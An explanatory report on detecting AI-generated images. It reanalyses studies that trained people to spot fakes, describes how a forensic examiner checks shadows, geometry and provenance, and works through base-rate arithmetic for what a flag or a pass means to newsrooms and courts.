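Kamali and colleagues report a gain of 9 percentage points, driven by a gain of 14 points on photographs. These figures are probably not the effect of the training. The group that saw set B first improved by about 10 points and the other group by about 1 point, and the reported gain is the difference between the two. Because both groups received the training, subtracting one improvement from the other removes any benefit they shared. The remainder mainly reflects a difference in difficulty between the two sets of images.

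Comparing trained and untrained judgements of the same images gives a better estimate. The percentages below follow from the rounded averages in the study:

| Images | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, set A | 78% | 87% |
| Generated, set B | 77% | 84% |
| Photographs, set A | 67% | 71% |
| Photographs, set B | 61% | 63% |

On this reading, training improved recognition of generated images by about 8 points and of photographs by about 3, or 5 to 6 points overall. These figures fit the study's own analysis of sensitivity, which averages over both groups and shows a clear improvement in telling the two kinds of image apart, along with a small and statistically uncertain shift towards answering "AI".

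The training helped, apparently without making the analysts more suspicious of photographs, as some earlier training had done. Kamali and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which recognition of GAN faces rose by nearly 20 points while accuracy on real faces fell by 5. Matthew Groh, who trained the analysts, explains in Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026) that photographs are harder to judge because viewers can point to a flaw in a fake but can only note the absence of flaws in a real picture. Even after training, the analysts mistook about a third of the photographs for AI-generated images.

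### Whether the gains last and carry over

The evidence on whether the benefits last is mixed. When Geissler and colleagues tested people again after two weeks, those who had seen the illustrated hints recognised 68.4% of the generated images, compared with 63.5% for those who had received no instruction. This difference was no longer statistically significant. However, only 764 people returned, so a small lasting benefit could have gone undetected.

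Training worked better in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* (Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman, 2024), which used faces from StyleGAN2. The training combined instructions with many examples. Across four experiments with 661 people, participants did worse than chance without training and better than chance after it. In the experiments with a follow-up, they were still above chance 20 days later. The other three studies did not test how long the benefits last.

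There is less evidence on new generators. Geissler and colleagues taught people mostly with DALL·E 3 images and also tested them on Midjourney images, so some of what people learned may have carried over between generators of the same period. None of these studies trained people on one generation of software and tested them on the next. The analysts' test images came from 2024 versions of Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion.

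Training people to spot flaws in AI-generated images will probably become less useful as generators stop producing those flaws. Passport fraud presents a similar problem, since criminals can blend two people's faces into one photograph so that both can use the same document. Gray and colleagues cite a study in which training helped people detect these photographs when the hair and jawlines were visibly blurred. In another study, researchers removed those flaws and taught subtler signs, such as smooth skin, and the training had no effect.

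### Teaching the geometric checks

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have tested whether teaching people to draw the lines of a vanishing-point, shadow or reflection test improves their judgement of generated images. Geissler et al. and Kamali et al. taught physical errors only as something to look for, and as one of five topics, so neither study can show what that topic contributed.

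The analysts' written comments suggest that checking for violations of physics contributed little to their verdicts. The share of comments that mentioned such a violation fell from 20% before training to 7% afterwards, while more comments mentioned impossible objects and unnatural textures. This is weak evidence about how the analysts reached their verdicts, because comments were optional and there were fewer after training (115 compared with 250). But it would make sense for someone with half a minute per image to look for impossible objects, such as a chair with no legs, before comparing shadows.

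Kee and colleagues came closest to testing whether training helps when they taught five people the shadow test in an hour, but they did not compare these people with untrained judges, and their study predates image generators. A proper trial would give half the participants a drawing tool and practice in using it, and give the other half the same amount of time to examine the images without it. It would need to include photographs as well as generated images, because beginners who match the wrong points would mistake real photographs for fakes. It should also report how many images contained enough shadows or edges to measure.

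### How an examiner works through a picture

Hany Farid told a class at Berkeley that people scrolling through their phones might think they can see the difference. "Believe me, you can't," he said. "That's where our methods come in." His remarks appear in a June 2026 New York Times profile, excerpted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026).

In a Science profile quoted by Longreads, Farid analysed a video from Iran. He began by asking, as he has for two decades, whether the scene was consistent with real-world physics. He calls 3D reconstruction "a huge part" of his work. He has also helped develop tools for videos of people, which compare a speaker's mannerisms and voice with genuine recordings or measure the slight changes in skin colour that accompany each heartbeat. A still image can't show changes over time, so an examiner has to rely more on the scene and the file.

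Examiners can receive pictures like the generated image that someone posted in December 2025, after a minor earthquake, showing severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster, England. Kamali and colleagues report that Network Rail stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, which delayed 32 services.

Suppose an examiner receives a similar picture, said to have been taken at three in the afternoon. The quickest step is to trace its source by looking for earlier copies, asking whoever posted it for the original file and the frames taken just before and after, and checking for a provenance record. If a traffic camera shows the bridge intact at ten past three, the examiner doesn't need to analyse the picture's geometry.

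If the source remains unclear, the examiner can compare the picture with the real bridge. Software can build a three-dimensional model of the bridge from photographs known to be genuine and taken from different positions. The examiner matches several points in the disputed picture to the model, and the software calculates where the camera must have stood. Every undamaged part of the bridge should then line up with the model. With a focal length of 1000 pixels and a pier 50 metres away, a 30-pixel discrepancy corresponds to 1.5 metres, far more than a careful examiner's marking error.

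The software can also use the model to predict where each pier's shadow should fall, because the date, time and place determine the sun's position. The sun's compass direction changes by 15° an hour on average. If the shadows match one o'clock rather than the stated three o'clock, the picture may still be a real photograph with a false caption. It would pass the ordinary shadow test, because a single sun could have cast all the shadows.

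Reflections in the river give a separate test if the water is still. The examiner can also look for pixel traces across the whole image and in the damaged section alone. If a forger asked a generator to add the damage to a real photograph, the evidence would be in the broken edges, the rubble and their shadows.

Agreement between these checks is useful because they fail for different reasons. Compression can hide pixel traces without changing the scene's geometry, and a phone's portrait correction can bend an edge without changing who posted the picture. Agreement between three pixel-statistics detectors is much weaker evidence if they all respond to the same smooth texture. According to the abstract of Kupferschmidt's Science profile, Farid emphasises this combination of human expertise and forensic techniques, but acknowledges that the amount of AI-generated misinformation is overwhelming.

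### An investigation takes longer than a post

Farid told his students that he could still solve almost any case, but that each one took time. He said that an average social media post gets half of the attention it will ever receive in less than 90 seconds, and that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over."

If attention to a picture halves every 90 seconds, 10% of the total is still to come after five minutes and about 0.01% after twenty. Analysts who spend half a minute on the picture would reach a verdict before most of its audience had seen it. Kee and colleagues' trained analysts, who needed half an hour for the shadow test alone, would finish after nearly everyone had seen it.

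Real posts fade less evenly than this, because reposts bring new audiences and a picture can return months later. An examiner's slow verdict is still useful then, particularly if software can recognise copies. Farid helped to develop PhotoDNA, which platforms use to find known images of child sexual abuse by comparing the pictures' compact signatures. A similar system could attach an examiner's verdict to later copies of a fake within moments, although it could not help with the first upload.

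Some people have to act before anyone can establish whether an image is real. Network Rail could not keep running trains over a bridge that might have collapsed while someone analysed the shadows in the picture. Stopping trains because of a fake caused some delays, but ignoring a real picture could have killed people, so sending an inspector was the right decision even if the picture looked doubtful. A newspaper deciding whether to print the same picture can wait for the analysis, because an hour's delay does little harm and publishing a fake does a lot.

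### What a flag and a pass are worth

The value of a flag or a pass also depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a newsroom receives 10,000 images and 5% are fake. A physical consistency check flags 2% of the real photographs. It flags 80% of the fakes at first, but only 20% once generators avoid most errors.

| | Check flags 80% of fakes | Check flags 20% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 400 | 100 |
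| Photographs flagged | 190 | 190 |
| Flagged images that are fake | 68% | 34% |
| Fakes that pass | 100 | 400 |
| Photographs that pass | 9,310 | 9,310 |
| Passed images that are fake | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Passing the stronger check lowers the chance that an image is fake from 5% to 1.1%, but passing the weaker one lowers it only to 4.1%. A flag from the weaker check still raises the chance to 34%, but about two out of three images it flags are real.

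The trained intelligence analysts' problem would instead be false alarms. At the rates estimated above (about 86% detection of generated images and 33% false alarms), they would catch around 430 of the 500 fakes but also suspect more than 3,100 photographs. Only 12% of the images they suspected would be fake. An image they accepted would have about a 1.1% chance of being fake, the same as one that passed the stronger check. Trained analysts can therefore help choose which images to examine, but their judgement is a poor basis for accusing someone of forgery.

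Examiners would also need 295 hours to review the 590 images that the stronger check flagged, at half an hour each. Checking all 10,000 images by hand would take 5,000 hours.

### Newsrooms, courts and ordinary viewers

A newsroom has reason to investigate an image that a check flags, but passing the check is not enough to justify publishing it. An editor who receives a dramatic picture from a stranger should ask for the original file and other pictures from the same place, and try to reach a second witness. A forger can easily produce one convincing image, but a set of images has to show the same building from several positions, and each view gives an examiner more to compare. If none of this is available within the hour, the newsroom can report that the picture is circulating but unconfirmed.

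A court usually has more time and fewer images to examine, and the people involved already have a reason to dispute them. Suppose the other evidence makes a contested picture equally likely to be fake or real. Failing the stronger check then raises the chance that it is fake to 98%, and failing the weaker one raises it to 91%. The same flag that was usually wrong in the newsroom can therefore be persuasive in a trial. Passing the weaker check only lowers the chance from 50% to 45%, so a lawyer who presents a pass as proof of authenticity is overstating the evidence.

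These figures depend on the 2% false-alarm rate applying to the kind of picture in dispute. An examiner should be able to say how often comparable photographs, with similar lenses and compression, fail the same test. The court also needs to know about every check the examiner tried, because one failure among twenty checks is much weaker evidence than a failure on the only check run.

Ordinary viewers have neither the time nor the tools for this. Searching for a picture's source is better in principle than looking for errors by eye, but it needs some care. Kamali and colleagues cite research by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online sometimes made people more likely to believe misinformation. A search can turn up ten accounts that repeat a claim without identifying the photographer. The simplest useful habit is to wait before sharing, because a picture that matters will usually attract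 reporters who can check it.

### Where provenance records help

A provenance record can provide quick, positive evidence that a photograph is genuine, which a physical check cannot. Software can verify a camera's signature in seconds, and better generators do not make the signature easier to forge. Farid advises the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes such records. In an article for the initiative, he presents forensic techniques as one part of the larger system needed to restore trust in pictures.

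If 30% of the real photographs in the newsroom example arrive with a valid record from a trusted camera, and none of the fakes do, the newsroom can set aside 2,850 photographs without examining them. The share of fakes among the remaining 7,150 images rises only from 5% to 7%, so a missing record is hardly suspicious. If 95% of real photographs had records, only 975 images would remain and 51% of them would be fake, so a missing record would be a serious warning. Until records are that common, they will help much more with verifying real photographs than with detecting fakes.

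Some developers add watermarks to generated images, and finding one can expose a fake immediately. But Geissler and colleagues note that many fakes carry no watermark or usable metadata, which leaves a role for physical checks.

A camera's signature certifies only that the camera took the picture. Someone can photograph a generated image on a high-quality screen, and the camera will sign the result as a genuine exposure. An examiner may therefore still need to look for the screen's pixel grid or compare the scene with other pictures, even when the signature is intact.

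Records can also protect photographers from false accusations. If a politician dismisses a real picture as AI-generated, a signed original from a known photographer is much stronger evidence than a passed shadow test, which will not settle the argument. The photographer has to keep the original file, because the copy that spreads online may have lost its record when it was first uploaded.
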